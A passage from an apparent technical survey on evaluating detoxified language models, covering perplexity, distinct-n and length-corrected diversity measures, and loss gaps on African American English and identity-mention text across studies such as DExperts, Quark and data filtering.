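| GeDi | 60.03 | 60.03 | 60.03 |
| PPO | – | 14.27 | 14.27 |
| Quark | – | 12.47 | 12.47 |
| DPO | – | – | 21.59 |

Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest that unusually low perplexity together with low diversity is a sign of mode collapse, in which a model comes to produce only a narrow set of safe continuations. In the 2026 table, Quark and PPO have about half the original model's perplexity of 25.57, but this comparison is probably invalid. In the 2022 table, both are slightly above the original model, which scores 11.31. Lu and colleagues credit the row with 11.31 to the DExperts paper, but the figure in that paper is 25.45.

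The most likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues rescored GPT-2 with their own procedure, which gives lower numbers, and copied the other rows unchanged. Their sentiment-steering experiments contain a similar discrepancy, with a perplexity of 11.42 for GPT-2 where the DExperts paper reports 29.28. If this explanation is right, Quark raised perplexity by 10 percent, and PPO raised it by 26 percent, about as much as DExperts did.

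The toxicity figures in the 2026 table are another sign that its rows aren't comparable. PPLM and DAPT have expected maximum toxicities of 0.520 and 0.428, compared with 0.385 for the original model, so both methods appear to have made GPT-2 more toxic. In the DExperts paper, where one team measured all three, the original model scored 0.527. Saglam and Kalogerias reran every baseline because Perspective's scores change over time, and doing so also helps keep perplexity comparisons valid.

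Human raters found no general loss of fluency in Quark's text. They preferred it to GPT-2's for fluency in 26 percent of comparisons and preferred GPT-2's in 19 percent, a lead of 7 points for Quark. Its lead was 14 points over GeDi, 10 over PPLM and PPO, and 5 over DExperts and DAPT. GeDi, the least fluent system by these ratings, also had the highest perplexity, but perplexity was a poor guide to the ratings of the others. The original GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity in that table, yet raters still preferred Quark's text.

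### Why a low score can mean predictable text

DPO is a sounder example of a perplexity below the original model's. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) trained the DPO model themselves for *TRACE Back from the Future*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team. The DPO model's perplexity was 21.59, against 25.57 for GPT-2 Large. The entropy of its continuations, which measures how uncertain the model is about what it will write, fell from 52.06 to 39.52, and its distinct-2 fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

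The definition of perplexity explains how these changes can go together. If a model writes text with distribution p and the scorer predicts text with distribution q, the scorer's expected loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's text and D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the text departs from the scorer's predictions. Perplexity can therefore fall because the model writes more like the scorer or because it writes with less variety.

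For example, suppose the scorer gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that uses the words at exactly those rates has a divergence of zero, an average loss of 1.03 and a perplexity of 2.8. A model that always writes the first word has a lower perplexity, 2.0, even though its word frequencies match the scorer's probabilities less closely. Perplexity is lowest for text made up of the scorer's most probable words, whether or not that text reads well.

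Predictable text can still be fluent, though. On Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, DPO lowered perplexity from 15.75 to 14.39. A GPT-4 judge rated the DPO model slightly higher than the original for fluency (3.94 against 3.76) and slightly lower for diversity (2.86 against 2.93). These differences are small, but they are consistent with replies that each read smoothly and are more alike.

Weng and colleagues treat the original model's perplexity as the target. They expect successful detoxification to raise perplexity slightly, because the model has fewer continuations to choose from. The formula doesn't guarantee a rise, since ruling out continuations can also lower the entropy, but the original model's perplexity is still a better target than the lowest possible score.

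The measure is most informative when an evaluator varies the steering strength within one experiment. When Weng and colleagues strengthened the steering in their method, TRACE, toxicity probability fell from 0.026 to 0.016 and perplexity rose from 27.51 to 29.83. The model, the scorer and the prompts stayed the same, so the stronger steering probably explains the rise.

### Repetition and punctuation

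Repetition can lower perplexity much further than DPO did. Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each of their Wikipedia texts three times, which made the texts worse by any ordinary standard. Mean perplexity fell from 412 to 14, and it didn't rise for any text. With twelve repetitions, the mean was 4.8.

This happens because a language model predicts each token from the text before it, so it gives a high probability to a phrase that has already occurred twice. Suppose the scorer gives each of 20 ordinary tokens a probability of 0.05, for a perplexity of 20. If the text then loops for 30 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 3.5. The added length explains only some of the drop that Wang and colleagues measured, because the texts grew from an average of 87 tokens to just 114.

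Final punctuation, by contrast, lowered perplexity. Removing the last punctuation mark from each text raised the mean from 169 to 280. (The starting mean differs from 412 because the team kept very short texts in this test.) A 20-token limit often cuts a continuation off before its full stop, so an evaluator who trims one model's outputs to whole sentences should trim the other's the same way.

These tests used an old scorer and artificial damage, but the problem also occurs with a newer scorer and text that models actually wrote. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four language models toward topics such as yoga and coffee by editing their hidden states, which is also how several detoxification methods work. At the highest steering strengths, the outputs degenerated into loops such as "the one and only, the one and only". The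 scorer, Llama 3.1-8B, also rated the outputs' coherence, and its perplexities did not agree with those ratings.

Bhalla and colleagues suspect that repetitive text caused the mismatch, and they do not consider the perplexity results particularly meaningful. The same model produced both the perplexity and the coherence scores, so using a stronger model would not necessarily solve the problem. As a judge, the model was instructed to assess coherence, whereas perplexity measures only how predictable each token is.

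A detoxified model can have a mean perplexity close to the original model's and still produce bad text, because repetition lowers the mean and gibberish raises it. If half of a model's outputs are loops with a perplexity of 5 and the other half are garbled text with a perplexity of 46, the mean is 25.5, almost exactly the same as for the undetoxified GPT-2 Large.

### Dialect bias in the scorer

External perplexity probably also underrates the fluency of AAE text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicts AAE tweets less well than WAE tweets even before detoxification. If the scoring model has the same weakness, it will assign higher perplexity to AAE output than to equally fluent WAE output, and evaluators will mistake the difference for a loss of fluency.

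A single word can raise perplexity considerably. Suppose that after "she" the scorer assigns "is" a probability of 0.2 and "be", as in "she be working", a probability of 0.001. Choosing "be" instead of "is" adds 5.3 to the total loss. Over a 20-token continuation, this raises the average loss by 0.26 and the perplexity by 30 percent, which is more than the difference between GPT-2 and DExperts in the 2021 table.

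As a result, a method that makes a model answer AAE prompts in standard English could appear to improve the model's fluency. Including the AAE prompt in the scorer's input should reduce the penalty, because the scorer can then adjust its predictions to the dialect, but a prompt of a dozen tokens provides little information about the dialect.

This is an inference from how the measure works, but one result in the DExperts paper is consistent with it. Liu and colleagues generated text from the "expert" alone, a model they had fine-tuned on non-toxic online comments, and that text had a perplexity of 40.61. The fine-tuning may have made the model's writing worse, or GPT-2 XL may predict the style of online comments less well than that of web pages.

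An evaluator could test directly for dialect bias by running the scorer on human-written AAE and WAE sentences with the same meaning. AAE speakers could then rate the fluency of model outputs in both dialects. If the scorer gives AAE outputs a higher perplexity than WAE outputs that the speakers rate as equally fluent, it is biased against AAE.

### Two measurements with one name

Many papers write "perplexity" without saying whose text they scored or with which model. These two facts determine what a result means.

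| Who wrote the text | Which model scores it | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| People | The evaluated model | How well the model predicts human text (held-out perplexity) |
| The evaluated model | A separate model | How predictable the model's output is (external perplexity) |
| People | A separate model | How well the scorer predicts human text |
| The evaluated model | The evaluated model | How confident the model was in its own words |

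A single paper can contain more than one of these measurements. Yidou-Weng and colleagues state that LTLA reduces perplexity by roughly 10 to 15 percent, but this perplexity measures how well a small helper model predicts GPT-2's continuations. The external perplexity of the detoxified text rose from 25.57 to 29.81. A reader who confused the two would conclude that LTLA makes GPT-2 more fluent.

The distinction matters especially for weight edits. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, identify directions in a model's internal space that correspond to toxic words and remove them from the weights of its feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. A model edited this way could write worse text even if its held-out perplexity, measured on Wikipedia text for example, hardly changed. On human text, the model always predicts the next token from correct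 preceding words. When it generates text, every odd word it produces becomes part of the context for the next one, so small errors can build up into loops or nonsense that the Wikipedia test would not reveal.

### What to use alongside it

A grammar checker measures one part of fluency more directly. Some checkers apply written rules, while others are classifiers trained on sentences that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Bhalla and colleagues counted errors with LanguageTool, which has thousands of rules for grammar, spelling and capitalization. Higher error counts went with lower coherence ratings from Llama 3.1-8B, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96 depending on the model that wrote the text. A grammar checker doesn't measure whether a continuation is relevant to its prompt, and one built around standard English may well count "she be working" as an error, though it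 is grammatical in African American English.

Model judges can take the prompt into account. In the same study, people rated 100 outputs from each model without knowing how they had been produced. Their ratings' correlation with the judge's ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 small to 0.94 for Llama 3-8B. The r² values printed beside these correlations aren't their squares, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

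The judge also scored some repetitive outputs too highly. It gave a coherence score of 5 to an output that ended by repeating "initially", and the same score to a readable passage about yoga and meditation. An evaluator can test for this by adding deliberately looped and scrambled texts to the sample and checking that the judge scores them lower.

Human raters remain the standard for checking the automatic measures. To keep costs down, an evaluator can have them read a random sample and the outputs with the highest and lowest perplexities, where gibberish and loops are most likely to appear. Raters of AAE outputs should include speakers of the dialect.

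## Measuring variety with distinct-n

Because a model can lower its external perplexity by writing more predictable text, detoxification papers often also report a measure of variety. The usual one is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of words. Distinct-1 counts single words, distinct-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and distinct-3 counts triples. Low values mean that the outputs often repeat the same words or phrases.

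The table below gives a worked example with two invented sets of three continuations for the prompt "The referee was". No pair or triple spans two continuations.

| | Repetitive set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | "a very nice man", "a very nice person", "a very kind man" | "late for the match", "booed by both teams", "a retired school teacher" |
| Total words | 12 | 12 |
| Different words | 6 | 12 |
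| Different pairs | 6 | 9 |
| Different triples | 5 | 6 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

### How output length caps the score

The varied set repeats nothing, yet it scores only 0.75 on distinct-2 and 0.50 on distinct-3. This is because a continuation of four words contains only three pairs and two triples. If continuations average L words, the highest possible score is

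1 − (n − 1)/L

The ceiling applies to the DExperts results, since Liu and colleagues divided by the length of the text. Their code draws on the code for FUDGE, which steers text with a classifier trained on unfinished passages. The distinct-n function in *eval topic metrics*, a public copy of FUDGE's evaluation script, divides by the total number of words whether it counts single words, pairs or triples. It also splits text at spaces without removing punctuation, so "man" and "man," count as different words.

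The software library PaddleNLP divides by the number of n-word sequences instead. Its function would give the varied set 1.00 on all three measures, so a paper needs to state which denominator it used.

In the DExperts paper, GPT-2 Large scored 0.85 on distinct-3 with continuations of up to 20 tokens. If those continuations averaged 14 words, the highest possible score was 0.86. Ordinary output therefore probably scores so close to the maximum that distinct-3 can detect a loss of variety but hardly a gain.

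Distinct-n scores change with output length. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues had GPT-2 write 1,000 tokens instead of a short continuation, its distinct-3 rose from 0.86 to 0.948, but its distinct-2 fell from 0.87 to 0.787, presumably because a long text reuses many common pairs such as "of the".

### What happened to variety after detoxification

The DExperts paper reports these values for four of its systems.

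| System | External perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DExperts, large helper models | 32.41 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 52.02 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The full version of DExperts kept nearly all of GPT-2's variety by this measure. The anti-expert-only version uses the base model in place of the expert, so it steers away from toxic comments without steering toward harmless ones. Its distinct-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of diversity and suggest that the base model contrasts less effectively with the anti-expert than a specially trained expert does.

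Shorter continuations could explain much of the same drop. If the average length fell from 13.5 words to 7.5, the ceiling would fall by 0.06 for distinct-2 and 0.12 for distinct-3, close to the observed drops of 0.05 and 0.12. Repetition, by contrast, usually lowers distinct-2 at least as much as distinct-3, because every repeated triple contains a repeated pair. A continuation can have fewer words because it ends early or because it uses its 20 tokens on word fragments and strings of punctuation. There may be some repetition too, since shorter sets normally score higher on distinct-1 and this one didn't. The team released its generated texts, so anyone could check their lengths.

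GeDi's distinct-1 rose from 0.58 to 0.62 while its perplexity more than doubled. Disordered text can raise distinct-n because a misspelling such as "vistors" counts as a new word and a scrambled sentence contains many new word pairs. PPLM was a more extreme case in the paper's sentiment experiments. When it steered text toward negative sentiment, it had the highest distinct-2 of any system compared, at 0.87, and also the highest perplexity, at 181.78. Liu and colleagues attribute PPLM's poor fluency to occasional outputs with extremely high perplexity.

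DPO's results look more like a real loss of variety. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report a distinct-2 of 0.76 for DPO, down from 0.87 for GPT-2 Large, and a smaller drop in distinct-3, from 0.86 to 0.78. This pattern is expected when a model reuses phrases, though it doesn't show whether the phrases recur within one continuation or across several. Some loss of variety is reasonable after detoxification, but LTLA had a lower toxicity probability than DPO (0.015 against 0.026) and kept a distinct-2 of 0.85, so low toxicity doesn't require this much loss.

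### Three places to look for repetition

Distinct-n can measure repetition within one output, similarity among the 25 outputs for one prompt, or similarity across prompts, depending on which texts the evaluator pools before counting.

Scoring each output separately detects loops, and Welbl and colleagues used this method to remove degenerate PPLM samples. It can't detect a model that writes the same well-formed sentence in 25 separate outputs, because no single output contains repetition.

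Liu and colleagues pooled the 25 continuations of each prompt, computed distinct-n for the pool and averaged over prompts. This method detects 25 identical continuations but can miss an occasional one that repeats itself. Suppose 25 continuations have 12 words each and no word pair appears twice. Distinct-2 is then 275 distinct pairs divided by 300 words, or 0.92. If one continuation instead repeats "the man said" four times, the score falls only to 0.89.

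Neither method compares answers to different prompts. Imagine a detoxified model that responds to every prompt with the same 25 stock lines of 12 words each, such as "I think it depends on how you look at the whole situation" and "There are many sides to this and everyone should be heard out". The lines share no word pairs, so the model's distinct-2 is 0.92 on each prompt and on average. It would have an excellent toxicity score and look more varied than GPT-2.

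An evaluator can expose this model's repetition by pooling one random continuation from each of 100 prompts. The pool has 1,200 words but at most 275 different word pairs, so distinct-2 can't exceed 0.23. The right baseline is the original model's score on a pool of the same size, because even a good model repeats common pairs in 1,200 words.

FUDGE's script groups outputs by topic before counting, which is yet another way of pooling them. Papers that report "distinct-2" without saying which outputs they pooled may therefore have measured different things. A model that passes all three tests may still write dull text, because distinct-n counts different phrases but doesn't measure whether they are informative or suit the prompt.

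### Correcting for length

The ceiling penalizes short outputs on distinct-2 and distinct-3, but a second effect favors shorter text. Longer texts repeat more words, so the share of different words falls as a text grows. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to psychologists' use of the same ratio to study children's speech. Children who said more scored lower because every word they said added to the total, even if they had already used it.

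The team, separate from the one behind DExperts, tested the effect on sets of 2,000 texts. Some came from film subtitles and others from a program that drew words at random with fixed frequencies. In both cases, distinct-1 fell sharply as the texts got longer. The random texts show most clearly that the measure is at fault, because their word frequencies never changed.

Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words in the denominator with the number of different words to expect from a text of that length:

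EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the vocabulary size. A program that picks words at random with equal probability misses a particular word on one pick with probability (V − 1)/V, and on all C picks with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. The term in square brackets is therefore the probability that a particular word appears at least once, and multiplying it by V gives the expected number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues recommend using the same V for every system, such as the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary of BERT, an older language model.

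Suppose one model writes 20,000 words with 4,000 different ones, and another writes 40,000 words with 6,080 different ones. Their distinct-1 scores are 0.20 and 0.15, so the second looks less varied. The EAD formula gives an expected count of 14,672 different words for the first and 22,291 for the second. Dividing each actual count by its expected count gives both models an EAD of 0.27.

To check the correction against human judgment, the team had crowdworkers rate the variety of responses from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.42 for distinct-1 to 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. Ten systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The team also told the crowdworkers that new words are harder to add to longer sentences and asked them to judge whether a sentence was varied for its length.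 Crowdworkers who did so were likely to agree with a measure that adjusts for length.

EAD has a more serious limitation for detoxification tests, because it hardly changes the score of a small set. Twenty-five continuations of about 13.5 words contain roughly 340 words. Distinct-1 divides the number of different words by 340, while EAD divides it by 338, the number of different words expected if all 340 were drawn at random from 30,522 equally likely words. Real writing repeats words like "the" and "of" far more often than a random draw would, so if detoxification halves the length of the continuations, EAD will rise almost as much as distinct-1. The correction matters for pools of tens of thousands of words, such as a large test across prompts.

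The accuracy of EAD depends on the kind of text. Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that EAD scores on Twitter data still fell as texts got longer, and they advise evaluators to check how the score varies with length before using it. For a set of 25 short continuations, cutting both models' outputs to the same number of words is safer.

### Newer measures

*Diverse, not Short* (2025) extends the comparison between texts of equal length with a "diversity decile", which ranks a text's diversity score among those of other texts with the same word count. The ranking is based on 800,000 stories written by two language models. The method works with any diversity metric, including DSI, which measures how far apart in meaning a story's words are and, unlike distinct-n, favors long texts. A detoxification team could build a similar ranking from the original model's continuations.

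Developers can also prevent the length difference during training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can shorten a model's outputs. It adds a penalty to the training reward to keep the average length close to the original model's, and argues that correcting scores afterward doesn't work reliably when another language model judges the variety.

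Even when it is corrected for length, distinct-n counts paraphrases as variety. "The referee was a kind man" and "the official seemed like a gentle person" mean much the same thing but share only the words "the" and "a". *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) divides existing measures of diversity into measures of form (vocabulary and sentence patterns) and measures of content. One test of sentence patterns replaces each word with its part of speech and measures how well the result compresses. This would help detect the template-like replies that Shao and colleagues warn about, since a model can fill the same template with different words and still have a high distinct-n.

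Evaluators usually measure variety of content by turning each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computing how far apart the embeddings are. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports such a measure alongside distinct-n and EAD. Evaluators can also group outputs that have the same meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. If 25 continuations fall into five equal groups, the semantic entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. It is 0 if all 25 mean the same thing.

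*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) finds that the correlation between semantic entropy and wording-based measures varies across models and data sets. The paper takes this as evidence that semantic entropy measures something they don't. That may be right, but a noisy measure would also correlate unevenly, so the stronger test is whether people agree with how semantic entropy groups responses by meaning.

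Researchers disagree about how much length affects embedding measures. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) argues that squeezing a long text into one fixed-size embedding can blur differences in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between length and embedding diversity across its tasks. Answers to school mathematics problems averaged 137 words, with a diversity of 0.128, while answers to questions that invite common misconceptions averaged 142 words, with a diversity of 0.262. But those tasks differ in how many good answers a question allows, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of length within a single task.

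The same paper shows that sampling settings affect some measures more than others. Lowering a base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to 0.6 and changing the nucleus threshold reduced EAD by 18 percent and embedding diversity by 11 percent. A measure based on whether outputs imply or contradict one another fell by only 3 percent. Comparisons between detoxified and original models therefore need identical sampling settings, especially when the measure depends on wording.

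None of these measures alone rules out gibberish. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) addresses this by multiplying two quantities. The first is how hard the last of several responses is for a base model to predict after it has read the others, so it is high when the responses have little in common. The second is the reciprocal of the responses' perplexity, so it is low when they are incoherent. In its best result on sets of responses written by crowdworkers, the product separated more varied sets from less varied ones with an accuracy of 0.846, compared with 0.897 for an embedding measure. The product also fell at every stage of post-training for OLMo-2-7B, an open model, including DPO.

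The product correctly gave low scores to random noise and to sets that repeated one idea. But with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, sets of scrambled responses scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for readable sets with several different ideas. With the older GPT-2, the readable sets correctly scored higher, at 0.26 against 0.19. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that each readable set had only three distinct ideas among its ten responses, few enough for a base model to learn to predict them. Qwen also learned a template that the scrambled responses shared, but their score stayed higher. A single number also doesn't show whether coherence or variety has changed, so separate scores for each are more useful for diagnosing a detoxified model.

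### Reading perplexity and distinct-n together

Before comparing a detoxified model with the original, an evaluator should sample the original several times with different random seeds and compute both measures for each run. A difference between the models that is no larger than the spread across those runs is probably due to chance. The gap between two published distinct-2 scores for GPT-2 Large, 0.85 and 0.87, is larger than the gap the DExperts paper reports between GPT-2 and the full version of DExperts.

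The next table covers larger differences in external perplexity and distinct-n, both measured relative to the original model with the same scorer, prompts and sampling settings.

| | Higher distinct-n | Lower distinct-n |
|---|---|---|
| Higher perplexity | Suggests gibberish, misspellings or sudden changes of subject. Read the outputs with the highest perplexity. | Suggests outputs that break off early, or stock phrases that don't fit the prompt. Read the shortest outputs and those containing the most frequent triples. |
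| Lower perplexity | Suggests longer outputs, or possibly better writing. Compare lengths, then read outputs for unrelated prompts side by side. | Suggests loops or a narrow set of safe replies. Read the outputs with the lowest perplexity, then all 25 for a few prompts. |

GeDi belongs in the top left cell if the evaluator uses distinct-1, but its distinct-3 was slightly lower than GPT-2's, so it helps to check more than one value of n. Good AAE text can fall in the same cell, because the scorer may predict the dialect poorly and unfamiliar spellings count as new words. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts belongs in the top right cell on distinct-3, and DPO in the bottom right.

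A detoxified model can score close to the original on both measures and still be damaged, because loops and gibberish can cancel out in distinct-n, as they can in mean perplexity. The model with 25 stock lines might also look normal until the evaluator pools outputs across prompts.

Length alone can produce the result in the bottom left cell, which looks like the best one. In experiments by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, the original GPT-2's perplexity fell by almost half and its distinct-3 rose when it wrote 1,000 tokens instead of a short continuation.

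## Testing the model on text by and about marginalized groups

External perplexity and distinct-n measure the text that a detoxified model generates, usually from ordinary web prompts. A model can score well on both even if it has become much worse at predicting a tweet in African American English or a sentence about a gay couple. To check for this, evaluators measure the model's loss on human-written texts by and about different groups, before and after detoxification.

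### How the comparison works

The evaluator needs sets of texts that differ in dialect, or in the group they mention, but are otherwise as similar as possible. For dialect, the best texts are pairs of sentences that say the same thing in AAE and WAE. For topic coverage, the best are sentences from a single source, some about a minority group and some about a majority group. The evaluator then computes the model's loss gap on each set.

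The following results are invented.

| Test set | Loss before | Loss after | Loss gap | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAE | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 55 | 74 | 1.35 |
| AAE | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 148 | 270 | 1.82 |

The original model was already worse at AAE, and detoxification raised its loss twice as much on AAE as on WAE.

The perplexity ratio (perplexity after detoxification divided by perplexity before) equals e raised to the power of the loss gap, so the two measure the same change on different scales. A ratio of 2.1 corresponds to a loss gap of ln 2.1, or 0.74 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), and a ratio of 4.3 corresponds to a gap of 1.46 nats. A ratio of 2.1 also means that the model's probability for the actual next token has fallen, as a geometric average, to 48 percent of what it was.

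Subtracting one perplexity from the other is misleading. In the table, perplexity rises by 19 points on WAE and by 122 on AAE, which makes the damage to AAE look six times as large. But perplexity on AAE started higher, so it would have risen by 52 points even if both loss gaps had been 0.3.

Paired texts also make it easier to tell a real difference from noise. The evaluator can subtract the loss gap for one half of each pair from the loss gap for the other half and see how much the result varies. If the standard deviation is 0.8 across 400 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.04, so an average difference of 0.3 between the dialects is very unlikely to be due to chance.

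### GPT-2 on tweets

Xu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 medium with DAPT, PPLM and GeDi. For dialect, they used a 2020 collection by Sophie Groenwold and colleagues. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes it as 2,019 AAE tweets paired with versions that crowdworkers wrote in standard English. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to separate toxic pairs from non-toxic ones. For topic coverage, they gathered tweets containing any of 26 words, including "lesbian", "trans", "latino", "jew" and "muslims". They removed the tweets that Perspective rated as toxic and drew 1,000 at random from the rest.

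All three methods raised perplexity substantially on toxic WAE tweets, as intended, and less on non-toxic ones. The increase was disproportionately large on AAE tweets and tweets with identity mentions, although Perspective had also rated these as non-toxic. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions, so loss rose about twice as much on the latter (1.46 nats against 0.74).

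A gap of that size is hard to explain by the identity words alone. The difference between the two gaps is 0.72 nats per token, or 10.8 nats per tweet if an average tweet has 15 tokens. For a single word to account for all of it, PPLM would have to make that word almost 50,000 times less probable. It seems more likely that the model also became worse at predicting the words around the identity mention, or that the tweets were harder for it in some other way. An evaluator can check by recomputing the loss gap with the identity words excluded from the average.

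The identity-mention test also lacks a matched control. Its tweets came from a search of Twitter, while the WAE texts were rewritten versions of other tweets, so the two sets probably differ in subject and style as well. Some words on the list, such as "blacks" and "transgenders", may be more common in hostile tweets than in friendly ones, and Perspective won't have caught every hostile tweet. Tweets from the same search that mention "Christian" or "straight" would have made a better comparison.

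The dialect test controls for content but not fully for style, because the AAE texts are real tweets and the WAE texts are crowdworkers' rewrites of them. This difference could skew the comparison between dialects, since the detoxification methods use news-site comments as training data. If the rewrites read more like those comments than the tweets do, a model adapted to such comments will handle the rewrites better for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

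With DAPT, an evaluator can easily control for this by training a second copy of the model on the same number of comments, chosen without regard to toxicity, and measuring its loss gaps on the same tweets. Any damage that appears in both copies comes from the comments' style and subjects, while additional damage in the detoxified copy comes from selecting non-toxic comments.

### The effect of steering strength

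Xu and colleagues tested GeDi at different steering strengths (ω). Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. At the strongest setting they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. The difference in loss between the dialects grew from 1.1 to 6.0 nats per token. They report that stronger settings widened the difference for every method they tested.

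The ratio can grow so fast because ω is an exponent in GeDi's formula. Suppose the smaller model's estimate that the text is non-toxic is 0.5 with the next token in a tweet and 0.9 with nearly all the alternatives. The loss on that token then rises by about

ω · ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59ω

At an ω of 0.3, the added loss is 0.18 nats, which makes the token 1.2 times less probable. At GeDi's default of 30, it is 17.6 nats, which makes the token about 45 million times less probable. The loss grows roughly in proportion to ω, so the perplexity grows exponentially. If the smaller model rates more tokens as toxic in AAE than in WAE, the ratio between the two perplexities also grows exponentially.

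This is why Xu and colleagues lowered ω to 0.3 for their main comparison. The figure of 400 shows how the difference changes as steering gets stronger, but it is weak evidence about a model that someone would want to use. At such a setting the model may be nearly useless in both dialects, which a ratio alone can't show. A plot of both loss gaps against ω, with the toxicity score at each setting, would let readers judge the practical settings.

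### The general cost of filtering training data

Welbl and colleagues used loss tests to study data filtering, which Xu and colleagues had not examined. The table compares their unfiltered 1.4-billion-parameter model with versions trained on data filtered at three thresholds. Toxicity probability was measured on non-toxic prompts. The "least toxic" documents are C4 texts with a toxicity score below 0.1, and the "most toxic" have a score of 0.5 or more. The last row shows a smaller model, also trained on unfiltered text.

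| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity probability | Loss, least toxic documents | Loss, most toxic documents | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| None (417 million parameters) | 100% | – | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

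With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 (7 percent) on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 (34 percent) on the most toxic. Perplexity rose by 19 percent on the least toxic and to about 2.5 times its former level on the most toxic.

Mild filtering did little harm by these measures. Filtering at a threshold of 0.2 caused more than half of the total rise in loss on toxic documents, but it raised loss on the least toxic ones by only 0.03. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 was a much worse tradeoff. It lowered toxicity probability by only 0.03, while it raised loss on the least toxic documents by 0.15 and reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, by 9 points.

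Some of this lost coverage may have nothing to do with toxicity, because the strictest filter also removed 78 percent of the training documents. Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of overfitting on the smaller training sets, so a shortage of text is probably not the main cause. A narrower range of subjects and styles is a more plausible cause. Training another model on a random 22 percent of C4 would show how much of the lost coverage comes from the choice of documents.

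### Gender, ethnicity and dialect

To find out which groups detoxification harms, Welbl and colleagues measured loss on BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentences grouped by the kind of person they describe. They used 3,204 sentences about female and male actors and 7,657 about European, African, Asian and Hispanic or Latino Americans. The grouping relies on Wikipedia's own metadata, so a sentence can count as text about a group without containing an identity mention, which avoids the problems of a word list. But Wikipedia's neutral tone probably makes this a mild test, and these sets don't cover sexuality or religion.

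The unfiltered model had almost identical losses on sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. All the filtered models had a larger loss gap for women than for men, so filtering widened the difference.

Loss also rose more on text about the three minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. It rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for text about European Americans. An evaluator who looked only at the filtered model's losses could easily miss this larger increase. For example, if filtering raised the two losses by a hypothetical 0.35 and 0.25, they would become 3.81 and 3.93, and the model would still predict text about Hispanic Americans better.

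To test dialect, the team sampled 10,000 tweets from the AAE and WAE portions of TwitterAAE, which Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on WAE, so its perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on AAE. Welbl and colleagues suspect this is because only 0.07 percent of C4's documents are in AAE. Filtering raised the loss more on AAE than on WAE.

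Welbl and colleagues plotted the loss gap for each group but did not give the values, so their study is better evidence of which groups lost more than of how much more they lost. The direction of the gaps still agrees with Xu and colleagues' findings, although the two teams used different models, methods and texts. The objection that the minority texts were more hostile or informal also seems to apply less to Wikipedia sentences than to tweets.

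### Choices that distort the result

Many evaluators use a toxicity classifier to select "non-toxic" test text. This can remove the texts that detoxification affects most, because classifiers overrate the toxicity of AAE. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective scored 27.9 percent of the AAE tweets in TwitterAAE above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of the WAE tweets. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags 28 of 100 harmless AAE tweets, and the loss gap is 1.5 on the flagged tweets and 0.5 on the others, the average gap across all 100 is 0.78, but an evaluator who discards the flagged tweets will report 0.5.

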